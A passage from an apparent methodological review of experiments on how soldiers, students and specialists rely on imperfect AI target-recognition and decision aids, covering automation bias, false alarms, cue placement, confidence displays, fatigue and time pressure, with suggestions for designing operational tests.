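The last row is only an illustration, since the practice rounds had no time limit and the real ones did. But it answers the question a commander would ask: how often does this aid talk an operator out of a correct identification? The first row depends on how often the experimenters chose to supply wrong advice. With an aid that erred on one object in twenty instead of one in two, the same cadets would make far fewer such errors per 100 objects without being any better at resisting them. (They might well be worse, because people tend to lower their guard with an aid that is nearly always right.)

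The denominator matters even more for the rate of rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. If the advice was correct in half of the 1,592 public trials, the 718 counted as rejections would be 90 percent of those trials. That is hard to believe unless the count includes people who were right at first, saw the aid agree and kept their answer, which is not rejecting advice.

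Cadets were better at the task, so they probably had fewer wrong first answers for the aid to correct. The near-identical figures therefore don't show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. A proper comparison would measure how often each group refused the correction in only those cases. Even then, a refusal may reflect confidence in one's own judgment rather than distrust of the software, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Asking operators how sure they are before showing them the advice would help to separate the two.

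### Whether military education explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at using advice, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets were both more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers than the public was. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

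The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. In one set of figures, they switched 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. An army would want its officers to give more weight to tested equipment, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

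Lack of skill is the main rival explanation. A score of 52 percent on a two-way question is barely better than guessing, so many members of the public may have been unable to do the task. Someone who is guessing can sensibly take advice from a supposedly trained algorithm. The restriction to checkable images was meant to exclude such cases, but a person can check an image only if they can use the features.

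Adjusting for practice scores does not settle this. After the adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower than the public's. But five rounds with two choices each are a very crude measure of skill. If everyone had guessed, the scores would have had a standard deviation of 0.22, and the public's actual figure was 0.25. Most of the variation in the public's practice scores could therefore have been luck, in which case adjusting for them would remove little of a real difference in ability.

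The education explanation also lacks evidence that learning about AI protected the cadets. If it had, people with a stronger AI background should have followed wrong advice less often, but AI background had no detectable effect in the adjusted analysis. West Point may have helped in some other way, through practice at making decisions or a habit of taking identification seriously. Or the academy may select people who were already careful.

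Other differences between the groups raise more doubt. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues correctly reply that telling aircraft apart by their wings and tails has not changed, but people's willingness to believe an AI may have changed. The cadets were at an American academy and had volunteered through their course director, while the public sample came from nine countries. The survey could not test for errors of omission in either group, because every AI-advised trial included an explicit recommendation.

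The experiment shows that these cadets were less likely than these civilians to abandon correct answers after wrong advice. To test whether education was the reason, researchers could give AI training to a random half of a class and compare the halves. They could also make the images harder for the better performers until everyone was right about 75 percent of the time without advice, so that nobody was guessing and differences in skill no longer affected the comparison.

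### Students, pilots and drone operators

An older experiment seems to contradict the finding that people reject right advice more than they accept wrong advice. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, had 91 college students look for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. Some students had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. These students over-relied on the aid (misuse) at a rate of 0.27 and under-relied on it (disuse) at a rate of 0.13. Misuse was more common at all three levels of reliability.

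The contradiction may again come from the denominators, if the misuse rate is a share of the slides on which the aid was wrong and the disuse rate is a share of those on which it was right. A student with the 90 percent aid would then make about 6 misuse errors on 23 slides and about 26 disuse errors on 203. Misuse would be twice as likely per opportunity, but disuse would cause four times as many errors. With the 60 percent aid, misuse would cause more errors, about 24 against 18. A test report should therefore give error counts as well as the rates that describe the operator, to show which type of error harms the mission most.

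In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) tested French aircrew in a simulated attack on a ground target close to friendly forces. The participants were 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons. On each of 64 trials, a human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone supplied images of different places that both matched the target's description. A label gave each source's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent, and the participant had five seconds to choose an image.

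When the human and the drone were labelled equally reliable, the experienced aircrew chose the human's image 71 percent of the time and the students 60 percent. Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent and that the crews leaned towards the human instead. The students' preference and the difference between the groups could both be due to chance. The experiment also can't measure whether operators accept wrong advice, because the researchers balanced the images so that neither was the right answer, and preferring a colleague to a drone labelled equally reliable is not a mistake.

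Choosing the source labeled less reliable looks more like an error. When the human was labeled more reliable, experienced crews chose the drone's image 11 percent of the time and students chose it 24 percent of the time. When the drone was labeled more reliable, crews chose the human's image 28 percent of the time and students chose it 37 percent of the time. Both groups therefore rejected the source labeled more reliable more often when it was the drone. This is some evidence of algorithm aversion, although the labels were only text and no participant saw either source perform.

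The more experienced participants in this comparison were also older, so it can't show whether experience or age mattered. The same problem affects *Leading the Convoy*, an American experiment on choosing a convoy route that compared 29 special operations personnel, average age 38, with 126 students, average age 19. However, that experiment let participants follow their own reasoning instead of either adviser. A test of targeting aids needs that option too, because operators should sometimes trust neither of two conflicting sources.

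The study closest to a field test comes from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) put 22 qualified drone operators in the Army's flight simulator for an hour. Their main job was to find a particular person in a crowded civilian area. Meanwhile, an aid sent alerts with the locations of enemy armoured personnel carriers, and the operators had to check each location and confirm or deny the alert before it disappeared. Half of the operators received alerts that were false 10 percent of the time, and the other half received alerts that were false 30 percent of the time.

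The setting is a good model for tests with seeded errors because the operators used familiar equipment, had another task to do, and had to make a report that testers could score as right or wrong. But the researchers were trying to change how much operators trusted the aid, and the groups hardly differed on two standard trust questionnaires. They did differ on individual questions, such as whether they would believe the system over themselves when unsure, but with many questions, one such difference could easily be chance.

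The trial was also too small to provide strong evidence. The pandemic cut recruitment from a planned 34 operators to 22, and even 34 would have been enough to detect only a large effect. The disappointing result therefore does not overturn earlier studies in which people placed more trust in more reliable aids. Wilson and colleagues cite one such study, a 2009 experiment by Wang and colleagues with target identification aids in simulated combat.

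Trust ratings are a poor measure of whether operators follow an aid's advice, because an operator can report distrust and still confirm every alert, or praise the aid and still check each alert carefully. Wilson and colleagues recorded operators' actions with video and screen captures, but they reported only questionnaire answers, not how many false alerts operators confirmed or how many alerts for real vehicles they rejected. Dividing those counts by the total numbers of false and true alerts, respectively, would have shown whether the less reliable aid misled operators more often or made them reject correct information.

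## Varying the aid's errors and the way it shows its advice

Raising the score an aid requires before it draws a box reduces false alarms but increases missed targets. The aid in the drone example has a sensitivity of 3.29 at every threshold, but changing the threshold would greatly change what the crew sees on screen.

| Threshold | Targets boxed, of 20 | Non-targets boxed, of 980 | Share of boxes that are right |
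|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 164 | 11% |
| Middle (as before) | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| High | 17 | 10 | 63% |

The low threshold suits a crew that must not miss anything, but only if operators keep checking the boxes. Operators who repeatedly check boxes and find tractors may start to ignore the boxes, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. If they skipped half of the boxes at the low threshold, they would look at only about 10 of the 20 targets, compared with 17 if they checked every box at the high one. At the high threshold, the boxes are usually right, so operators may stop searching anywhere else and miss the three targets that have no box.

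A single hit rate mixes these two effects. Testers can distinguish them by scoring boxed and unboxed objects separately and comparing each group with unaided results on the same objects.

### Two false-alarm rates in a mine hunt

Navies tend to set a low threshold for reporting a mine when they search sonar images, because a missed mine can sink a ship. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested how this affects the operator. Seventy people from a Canadian university community, most of them students, looked for simulated mines, which were present in half of the images. They worked through two blocks of 50 images without help and two blocks of 100 with an aid that drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers changed the aid's threshold between the two aided blocks, but in both it was right on 83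 percent of the images, with a d′ of about 2.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, of 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines, of 50 | 11 | 5 |
| A rectangle multiplies the odds of a mine by | 6.5 | 3.75 |
| No rectangle divides the odds of a mine by | 4 | 7.6 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. In the first column, for instance, a rectangle appears on 78 percent of the images with a mine and 12 percent of those without, and 78 divided by 12 is 6.5. Someone making the best use of the aid would therefore trust a rectangle less when false alarms are common, and trust the absence of one less when false alarms are rare.

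The researchers told one group the false-alarm rate before each aided block and left the other group to work it out. People who didn't know the rate became readier to report a mine when the aid raised more alarms. Their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01, about a fifth as much as the aid's, which fell from 0.20 to −0.29. The informed group's criterion hardly changed (1.12 to 1.09). That group also trusted the aid more, but was no better at telling mines from other objects.

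The aid didn't help either group find mines. Participants were right on 70 percent of the images in the first unaided block and 84 percent in the second, and on 81 and 82 percent with the aid. A tester who had used only the first unaided block as a baseline would have credited the aid with a large gain that practice alone could explain. Knocton and colleagues warn designers about high false-alarm rates, because sensitivity was significantly lower with the alarm-prone aid than in the second unaided block. The evidence for that warning is thin, because the two aided blocks did not differ significantly from each other and the participants were novices, who may take false alarms for mines more easily than trained sonar operators would.

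The uninformed group seems to have done the opposite of the Israeli image analysts described earlier, who said "target" less often as the aid's boxes became less reliable. Both results can be true, because the Israeli researchers scored only objects inside boxes and the Canadians scored every image. When an aid draws more boxes, people can trust each one less and still report more mines. For example, accepting 80 percent of 45 boxes gives 36 reports, while accepting 70 percent of 57 gives about 40.

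### Gunners with a second job

False alarms and misses may also affect different tasks. In some experiments by Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms made people worse at the task the alarm was meant to help with, while frequent misses made them worse at their other tasks, because they kept going back to check the raw picture. In a later experiment by the same group, false alarms hurt both tasks. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, suspected that differences between people might explain the conflicting results.

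In one experiment, 24 students in a simulated armoured vehicle each searched for ten enemies and ten civilians along a route while also supervising or driving a robot and answering questions over a headset. A red dot on the screen and a vibration at the waist pointed towards suspected enemies. Half of the students got alerts for all ten enemies, plus eight false alarms. The other half got no false alarms, but were alerted to only two of the ten enemies. Both aids were right 60 percent of the time and, with the usual half-case correction, had a d′ of about 0.94, so they differed only in their alert threshold.

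| Average over the three robot tasks | Many false alerts | Many missing alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies found | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians found (never cued) | 36% | 49% |

The table suggests that frequent alerts helped students find enemies but made them overlook other people, though Chen and Terrence don't report either average difference as significant. Their main finding is that the effect on finding enemies depended on how well students thought they could control their attention. Those who rated themselves good at it found more enemies with the mostly silent aid. They apparently ignored many alerts and searched for themselves. Those who rated themselves poor at it found more with the alarm-prone aid. They followed the alerts, which worked well when the alerts covered every enemy and badly when they covered only two.

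With 12 students per aid, each of these comparisons rests on only about six people of each kind. For civilians, Chen and Terrence call the corresponding interaction significant, but the statistic they print would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, above the usual 5 percent limit. The reversal needs repeating before anyone uses a questionnaire to assign gunners. If the reversal is real, though, the threshold matters to nearly every gunner, and a test that reported only averages could still show almost no effect.

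### False marks and missing marks

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) reports a clearer difference. The researchers asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes. Software placed tank icons above objects with 25 to 100 percent reliability. One group's software left some tanks unmarked, and the other group's put tank icons above some houses.

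False marks made people less accurate than they were with no marks at all, even when fairly few were wrong, but missing marks never did. People with the false-marking software were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people in the other group, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. The tanks they missed all had icons above them. People spent less time on each scene as the number of false marks rose, whereas those who faced missing marks searched for longer. Trust ratings were similar in the two groups, so participants may not have noticed that their accuracy had suffered.

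The design exaggerates the difference, though how much is unclear. At 25 percent reliability, one group searched for 36 tanks, of which 9 had icons. The other group searched for 9 tanks, all with icons, among 27 houses that also had icons. Tanks were therefore rarest where false marks were most common, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Adding marked houses without removing any tanks would have avoided this. Everyone also did the unaided scenes before the aided ones, so practice could have hidden some harm from missing marks.

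These experiments differ enough to explain much of their disagreement. In the mine hunt, the false-alarm rate only doubled, and an image seldom had more than one rectangle to check. In the tank search, up to three quarters of the icons were wrong, and several could appear at once. The tanks stood in the open and there was no time limit, so people could make up for missing icons by looking harder. Monfort and colleagues accept that the result might reverse in a more difficult search. Some of Chen and Terrence's gunners, who also had a robot to watch, appear to have done much worse when alerts were missing.

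The disagreement also undermines a popular rule of thumb from Wickens and Dixon's 2005 review, which concluded that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable is worse than none. In the tank search, software that marked only a quarter of the tanks did no measurable harm. "Reliability" combines false marks and missing marks in one percentage, so two aids with the same figure can have quite different effects. A specification needs to include both the aid's hit rate and its false-alarm rate at the threshold the unit will use.

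### Marks that hold the eye

Cueing some objects can make people less likely to notice others. In an experiment that Chen and Terrence published in 2007, perfectly reliable cues helped gunners find more enemies, but the gunners noticed fewer of the civilians, whom the aid never cued. Michelle Yeh and colleagues had earlier compared cues on a hand-held screen with an arrow in a head-mounted display. Soldiers did better with the arrow when it was right and worse when it pointed at a non-target. The arrow also made them less likely to notice dangerous targets that had no cue.

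In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off with 56 students who wore see-through headsets in a room containing 48 objects built from toy bricks. The students studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it. In some trials, an arrow pointed to the object. In others, a small map showed its position or the picture stayed in view. For half of the students, 17 percent of the trials had a faulty cue. In those trials, a similar object stood in the target's place, and the right response was to report that the target wasn't there.

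| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Right answers when the cue was faulty | 13% | 43% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the last figure as 57 percent, but that appears to be the error rate.) The map gave almost the same results as the arrow. Students took an average of 41 seconds when they overruled a faulty arrow and 11 seconds when they followed it, so checking was possible but slow. Without a cue, students were right 65 percent of the time.

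The comparison slightly favors the picture, because a faulty arrow pointed at the wrong object, while the picture still showed the true target and students could compare it with whatever they found. Each student also saw only two faulty trials per type of cue. Even so, the figures show why no single reliability requirement can cover every display. If students behaved the same way at other error rates, the arrow would beat unaided search only when it was right more than about 68 percent of the time, and the picture only when it was right more than about 59 percent. The arrow would beat the picture above 77 percent. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally serious, so a commander who cares most about attacks on the wrong object would want a more reliable arrow.

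The checkpoint experiment in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* found little sign that boxes narrowed soldiers' attention. While watching an approaching figure, soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window. They did so 87.5 percent of the time, with no clear difference between displays. But the civilian appeared in about 80 percent of the trials, always in one of four windows, and kept moving, so soldiers didn't need to search very hard. To test whether boxes make soldiers miss unmarked targets, testers need unmarked targets that are rare and could appear anywhere.

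The soft glow in that experiment had worked well in earlier research on still images. In a moving scene, soldiers found it more frustrating than having no aid, and some complained of eye discomfort. They spent less time looking at the highlighted figure, possibly because the glow seemed to flicker. Soldiers using the glow noticed 81 percent of the civilians who appeared while they were looking at that figure, compared with 90 percent of those whose timing did not depend on their gaze. A display that works on satellite photographs may therefore need to be tested again before it is used in a headset.

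### Marks in the wrong place

Software can identify the right object and still draw the mark beside it, because of errors in the sensor, the headset or its calibration. At one kilometre, an error of one degree moves the mark about 17 metres. In a crowd standing half a metre apart, that puts about 35 people between the mark and the target.

The US Army's night-vision laboratory has measured how misplaced marks affect search time. In the 2019 experiment by Graybeal and colleagues, soldiers searched for an armed person. At the longest range, a mark four degrees off made them 8.4 seconds slower than a perfect mark, but 23 seconds faster than no mark. At close range the error made no meaningful difference. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (2024), Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues repeated the task with larger errors and with crowds of different density. They analysed results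 from 29 soldiers, who had 60 seconds for each search. At the longest range, the average search times changed as follows.

| Error of the mark | Compared with no mark | Compared with a perfect mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 18.1 s faster | 3.1 s slower |
| 3° | 13.4 s faster | 7.9 s slower |
| 5° | 12.9 s faster | 8.4 s slower |

The zoomed view was 2.7 degrees wide. When a soldier zoomed in on a mark that was three or five degrees off, the target was outside the picture either way, which may be why the two errors hurt performance about equally. Marks helped most where the search was hardest. Without a mark, soldiers at the longest range found the armed person in 93 percent of the sparsest crowds but only 39 percent of the densest.

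These results support only the claim that a roughly placed mark speeds up the search for someone who is definitely there. Every scene contained one armed person, and the mark always related to that person. Nobody carried a shovel or anything else that looked like a rifle. In 2024, the researchers also counted an answer as correct if it fell within 1.35 degrees of the target, which at one kilometre is about 24 metres to either side. That margin is reasonable for measuring search time, but the score can't show whether a soldier picked the armed person or a bystander. In 2019 the limit had been half a metre. A weapon sight test needs a limit that strict, and bystanders near the mark who could be mistaken for the target.

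Even within this series, how much an error hurt performance changed with the task. In a pilot before the 2019 experiment, soldiers searched a narrower area and turned the sensor more slowly. At long range, they did little better with a mark four degrees off than with no mark.

### Showing how sure the aid is

If operators could see how confident the aid is, they might check its doubtful answers and accept the others. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested this in the checkpoint task in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. A bar or a row of ten dots above the box around the approaching figure filled up to show the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer. The researchers expected the displays, especially the dots, to improve decisions,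 but in the data from 29 soldiers, neither display clearly changed the overall error rate.

The average may hide some harm. When figures in the clearest camouflage started far away, 18 percent of the soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong with the box alone, compared with 39 percent with the bar and 33 percent with the dots. In this task, a wrong "enemy" answer means shooting a friend. When the figures started closer, the shares were 10 percent with the box alone, 10 percent with the bar and 5 percent with the dots. Gardony and colleagues think that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they couldn't see the figure well, which was also when the estimate was least accurate.

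The numbers are too uncertain to establish this. The plausible ranges for the box alone (6 to 34 percent) and the dots (20 to 47 percent) overlap. The range printed for the bar must be a misprint, because it doesn't include the bar's own figure. The researchers tested whether "enemy" and "friendly" answers differed within each display, but did not directly compare the displays. A larger trial could settle the question, and it should come before anyone fields such a bar.

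Recent civilian experiments on confidence displays give mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people's reliance improved significantly when they could see the AI's confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence made participants agree with the AI less and take longer, and their performance dropped slightly. The paper attributes the drop to over-reliance, but since participants agreed with the AI less, they may instead have rejected some correct advice.

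A confidence display can help only if operators know how reliable the scores are. *Learning to Trust* (2026) shows that people can learn this over repeated trials. They learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one whose high scores meant that it was probably wrong. To learn this, people need to find out whether the AI was right. Operators in the field often never find out, so a test that gives them feedback after each image will probably overstate how well they will interpret the scores in service.

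Asking operators how confident they feel can't replace scoring their answers. Nurse schedulers in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) felt less confident when the software showed the uncertainty of its forecast, but their confidence was unrelated to how well they did. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt more confident when the AI displayed high certainty. They felt almost as confident after wrong advice as after right advice, averaging about 5.7 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

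### When explanations make things worse

An aid could also explain its label, for instance by highlighting the gun barrel that led it to classify a vehicle as a tank. This is meant to help operators notice when an explanation makes no sense, but in several recent experiments, explanations made people more willing to agree with the aid or more sure of themselves.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared interfaces that showed an AI's advice in increasing detail. With the most detailed one, people followed the advice more often than with the plainest, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed 77 percent of the correct advice, up from 68 percent, and overruled 35 percent of the wrong advice, down from 44 percent.

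Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the advice is right. In the experiment it was right 75 percent of the time, so on a yes-or-no question the change would raise people's accuracy from about 62 to 67 percent. In the drone example, only 28 percent of the aid's flags are right. If operators responded to those flags the same way, the richer interface would lower their accuracy on flagged vehicles from about 51 to 47 percent. A test with mostly correct advice could therefore lead evaluators to recommend an interface that makes operators less accurate in service.

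Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37 percent of questions correctly on their own and 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy was 49 percent. A commander who relied on such people would receive more confident reports that were no more accurate.

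*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text, and wrong pictures and wrong text together could doubly mislead them. An aid would combine both errors if it labelled an excavator "tank" and highlighted its arm as a gun barrel. People were more likely to question the AI when the picture and the text contradicted each other.

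Alternatively, operators could assess the evidence before they see the label. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who saw its two best answers adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer did not show the same signs of over-reliance. Operators could likewise record whether a vehicle has tracks and a turret before the targeting display shows "tank", though testers would have to check whether operators have time for this.

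Making operators more suspicious is not enough, because a display that helps them resist wrong labels may also lead them to reject some correct ones. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an art task in which the people who performed best under misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42).

### What to hold fixed and what to vary

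The cleanest way to compare thresholds is to record the aid's score for every object once, then change only which objects get a box. This keeps the scenes, the real targets and the aid's sensitivity the same. Operators also need equal practice in every condition, and the same information about the aid unless the test is comparing the effect of that information. The following variations cover the failures seen in these experiments.

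| What to vary | Settings | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The one planned for service, one lower and one higher | Answers on boxed and unboxed objects, scored separately |
| Type of error | False boxes added without removing real targets; boxes removed from real targets | Extra false alarms and extra misses compared with the unaided baseline |
| Form of the mark | The planned display and a plainer one | How many rare, unmarked targets operators find |
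| Position of the mark | On the target, and off by the largest error measured on the real equipment | Search time, and whether operators pick the exact object |
| Displayed confidence | Accurate, and too high by a realistic amount | How often operators accept wrong advice at each level of confidence |
| Explanation | Present and absent, for right and wrong labels | Wrong labels accepted and right labels rejected |

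Testing every combination is impractical, because each needs enough wrong advice to measure its effect on operators. Testers can start with the threshold and display the unit will use, plus an unaided baseline, and then change one thing at a time. They should also test any combination that looks particularly risky, such as a low threshold with a very eye-catching mark, because changing one thing at a time can't show how two changes interact.

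Some sensors under development will let soldiers adjust the threshold themselves. Monfort and colleagues worry that soldiers will lower it, because missing an enemy feels more dangerous than checking another false alarm, and that they will then get worse at finding enemies without realising it. If the fielded system has such a control, the test should include it and record the settings operators choose.

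A result from one threshold or display is weak evidence about another, because operators respond to what a box means and how strongly it draws their attention. In the mine hunt, the same rectangle was much weaker evidence after the threshold changed, although the aid was right just as often. Smaller changes to a test can matter as much. Between the two checkpoint experiments, the Army researchers shortened the longest starting distance, added a points score and made a few trials end without warning, and the error rate on the clearest camouflage rose from about 7 percent to 27 percent.

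## Testing under fatigue, time pressure and workload

Most people in the experiments described so far were rested and safe. Operators in the field may be short of sleep, short of time, busy with another job or afraid. All four conditions are called stress, but they can push an operator in opposite directions. Hurried luggage screeners in one experiment became less ready to report a weapon, whereas warnings of an attack probably made the *Vincennes* crew more ready to see an enemy. A test that combined time pressure with warnings of an attack might find no change in the criterion because two large effects had cancelled out. Testers therefore need to vary the four conditions separately before combining any of them.

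### Lack of sleep

A Navy experiment tested an automatic target cuing aid with sonar operators during a night without sleep. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, recruited 41 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. They analysed results from 36, excluding five who might have slept.

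The operators stayed awake for just over 24 hours and searched four stretches of simulated seabed, one each at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each stretch contained five targets and five objects of other types. The aid drew a dashed circle around suspected targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. It missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The rates of both errors match those of equipment in service, and the Navy keeps them secret. Each operator worked without the aid in one of the two daytime sessions and with it in the other three sessions.

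The schedule did tire them. Their average sleepiness rating rose from about 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale. An alertness score calculated from their wristband data fell from over 80 in the daytime to 58 before the last session, well below the threshold of 70 for a high risk of errors from fatigue.

| | Alert, no aid | Alert, with aid | After midnight, with aid | Next morning, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
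| Hit rate | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (A′, from 0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Wrong circles accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right circles rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |

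The false-alarm rates cover only objects on which the operator recorded a decision. Leaving out every rock that an operator correctly scrolled past makes the rates look high, so they aren't comparable with ordinary false-alarm rates. It also lowers A′, a measure of sensitivity that is calculated from hits and false alarms and equals 0.5 for guessing.

Smith and colleagues give effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The aid made almost no difference to alert operators (0.02 for hits and 0.07 for A′). With the aid, detection stayed steady through the night. But between the daytime and the last session, confidence in false alarms rose by 0.51 (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.99) and trust in the aid fell by 0.57 (0.20 to 0.94). Confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6, so confidence ratings became less reliable for telling correct reports from false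 alarms (an effect of 0.43).

The Navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a tired crew could find just as many threats as a rested one and still send divers or vehicles to more harmless objects. Although the operators' trust fell, they accepted and rejected circles about as often as before.

The experiment can't show that the aid protected the operators from fatigue, because nobody worked both tired and unaided. The aid added almost 20 percentage points if tired operators would have found only 60 percent of the targets alone, but nothing if they would have found 79 percent. Smith and colleagues favour the view that it added nothing, because similar operators in their earlier experiment kept up their performance through a sleepless night without an aid, which they attribute to expertise and learning.

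The operators were tired in the third and fourth sessions, so practice from the earlier sessions may have hidden some of the harm fatigue did to their performance. Their trust in the aid may also have fallen because they had seen more of its mistakes, not because they were tired. Letting operators practice before the first session until their scores stopped improving would have reduced both problems.

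Smith and colleagues explain that they could not keep such specialised people for a second night, but one night would have been enough for the missing comparison. Half of the operators could have worked without the aid after midnight, and the other half could have worked without it the next morning. The study would then have measured less precisely how aided performance changed during the night.

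Other research suggests that sleep loss harms some abilities much more than others. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, errors roughly doubled on one kind of trial and stayed level on another, and people more often failed to respond. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. Yet *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* found that tired people used different information to choose, but their attitude to risk did not change. These findings do not predict which way an operator's criterion will move, because calling a doubtful object a target and dismissing it can both be risky. The sonar operators' bias towards "target" lasted all night and did not clearly change.

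### Time pressure

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate for each image. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round.

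The researchers measured how much weight people gave the advice. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, then

weight = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

Someone who first says 20 percent, sees the AI's 40 and settles on 30 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. When wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the average weight was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

Those two figures are weak evidence because each covers only 19 cases. The difference of 0.07 is smaller than its standard error, about 0.09 if the cases are independent. The specialist gave way in all of these cases, so the weights can't show whether time pressure makes people give way more often. The counts suggest that it didn't, with 19 such cases among 280 estimates in each condition.

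The results for all images are more convincing. The journal version, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), reports that the average weight specialists gave the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. More experienced specialists gave it less weight.

Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7 percent, but they divide by all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. The share of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned must be higher, as with the West Point cadets. Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, and a specialist could easily estimate 24 percent the first time and 27 percent two weeks later. A second round without advice would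 have shown how often that happens.

The experiment partly resembles a soldier's task because experienced people judged difficult images quickly with a real, fallible AI. But a pathologist can adjust an estimate partway towards the AI's number, while an operator has to accept or reject the label "tank". Rosbach and colleagues also note that hospital deadlines come from the volume of work, not from a countdown on each image. A soldier's backlog also grows when he takes too long over one vehicle. The results make it plausible that hurried operators will rely more on an AI aid, but they can't be used to estimate how much more.

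A face-matching experiment is a better model for a test because it measured people at three levels of time pressure. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of photographs for ten, five or two seconds. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated algorithm that was right 92 percent of the time, and then judged again.

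| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |
| 5 s | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 s | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |

The second column follows from averages that Hua and colleagues report. Between the longest and shortest viewing times, accuracy fell by 4.8 points without advice but by only 2.2 points with it, so here the aid offset part of the loss. The sonar experiment could not have shown this, because it had no equivalent of the bottom figure in the second column.

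People changed more answers under time pressure, mainly because they made more mistakes and so disagreed with the algorithm more often. They switched to the algorithm's answer in about 42 percent of disagreements when they had ten seconds and 45 percent when they had two, assuming that their errors were independent of the algorithm's and that every change was towards its answer. It is unclear whether time pressure made them accept more of the algorithm's errors. Wrong advice lowered accuracy at every level of time pressure, and by more at the two shorter times, but the algorithm made only two errors per level, so the difference could be due to chance.

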